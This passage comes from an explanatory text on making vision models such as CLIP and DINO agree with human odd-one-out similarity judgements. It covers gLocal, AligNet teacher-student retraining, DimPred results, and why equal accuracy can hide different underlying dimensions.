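For a CLIP model, a transformation fitted to human choices with only an ordinary penalty on W preserved the nearest neighbour of 12.2% of images. gLocal preserved it for 76.3%, with only marginally lower agreement with people. Most images are therefore likely to have new nearest neighbours after an ordinary transformation, so the original model's top-weighted images may no longer show what the transformed dimensions represent.

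The 2024 study goes further and retrains the whole network, in a procedure called AligNet:

1. Learn a linear transformation that makes a large SigLIP model, the teacher, agree with human choices in THINGS. This raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. Use the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters.
3. Make ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probability for each possible choice.
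4. Train another model, the student, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from its original parameters.

After this training, all the students in the earlier table scored between 60% and 63% on THINGS. When they copied a teacher that had not learned from human choices, they scored between 46% and 50%, so the human judgements account for most of the gain. The training had less effect on fine judgements, and DINO's score on the fine triplets in Levels did not change.

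Muttenthaler and colleagues found that retraining also made the models' representations much more alike. Retraining is useful for building a model that agrees with people, but it makes the student poor evidence about self-supervised learning. An animal dimension in the retrained DINO may come from the human choices, or from the captions that its SigLIP teacher learned from. To study what DINO learned by itself, a researcher has to extract and label its dimensions before this retraining.

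Models that better match human similarity judgements do not always better predict human behaviour in other tasks. Demircan and colleagues tested gLocal and two other methods of making models more human-like, and none consistently improved predictions of people's choices in the learning tasks. gLocal did improve predictions for some models, but it had learned from judgements of THINGS objects, which also appeared in these tasks.

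### Why good predictions can come from different dimensions

In many triplets, people and VGG-16 picked the same odd one out for different reasons, and overall accuracy barely reflects such differences. If a person groups objects by kind and a model groups them by fur, but only 40 of 1,000 triplets separate the two properties, the model can be wrong on all 40 and lose only four percentage points. Testing on held-out images does not solve this, because the dogs and cats in those images are furry too.

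Two sources can also predict human similarity judgements equally well while containing partly different information. In the DimPred study, people rated new images on the 49 dimensions, and similarities calculated from their ratings correlated with human judgements at 0.80 and 0.84 in two sets. Predictions from a CLIP network reached 0.81 and 0.85, which the researchers take as a sign that the network used largely similar information. But averaging the rating-based and CLIP predictions raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.88, so their errors must have been partly different. Some of that difference may be noise in the ratings, and some may come from properties that only the ratings or only the network captured.

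A more direct test uses triplets built from the same kind of exceptions that help to check a label. Given a dog, a frog and a fur hat, someone who groups by kind would pick the hat as the odd one out, while a model that groups by fur would pick the frog. Researchers can choose many such triplets before seeing any answers, collect human judgements, and report the model's accuracy on these triplets separately.
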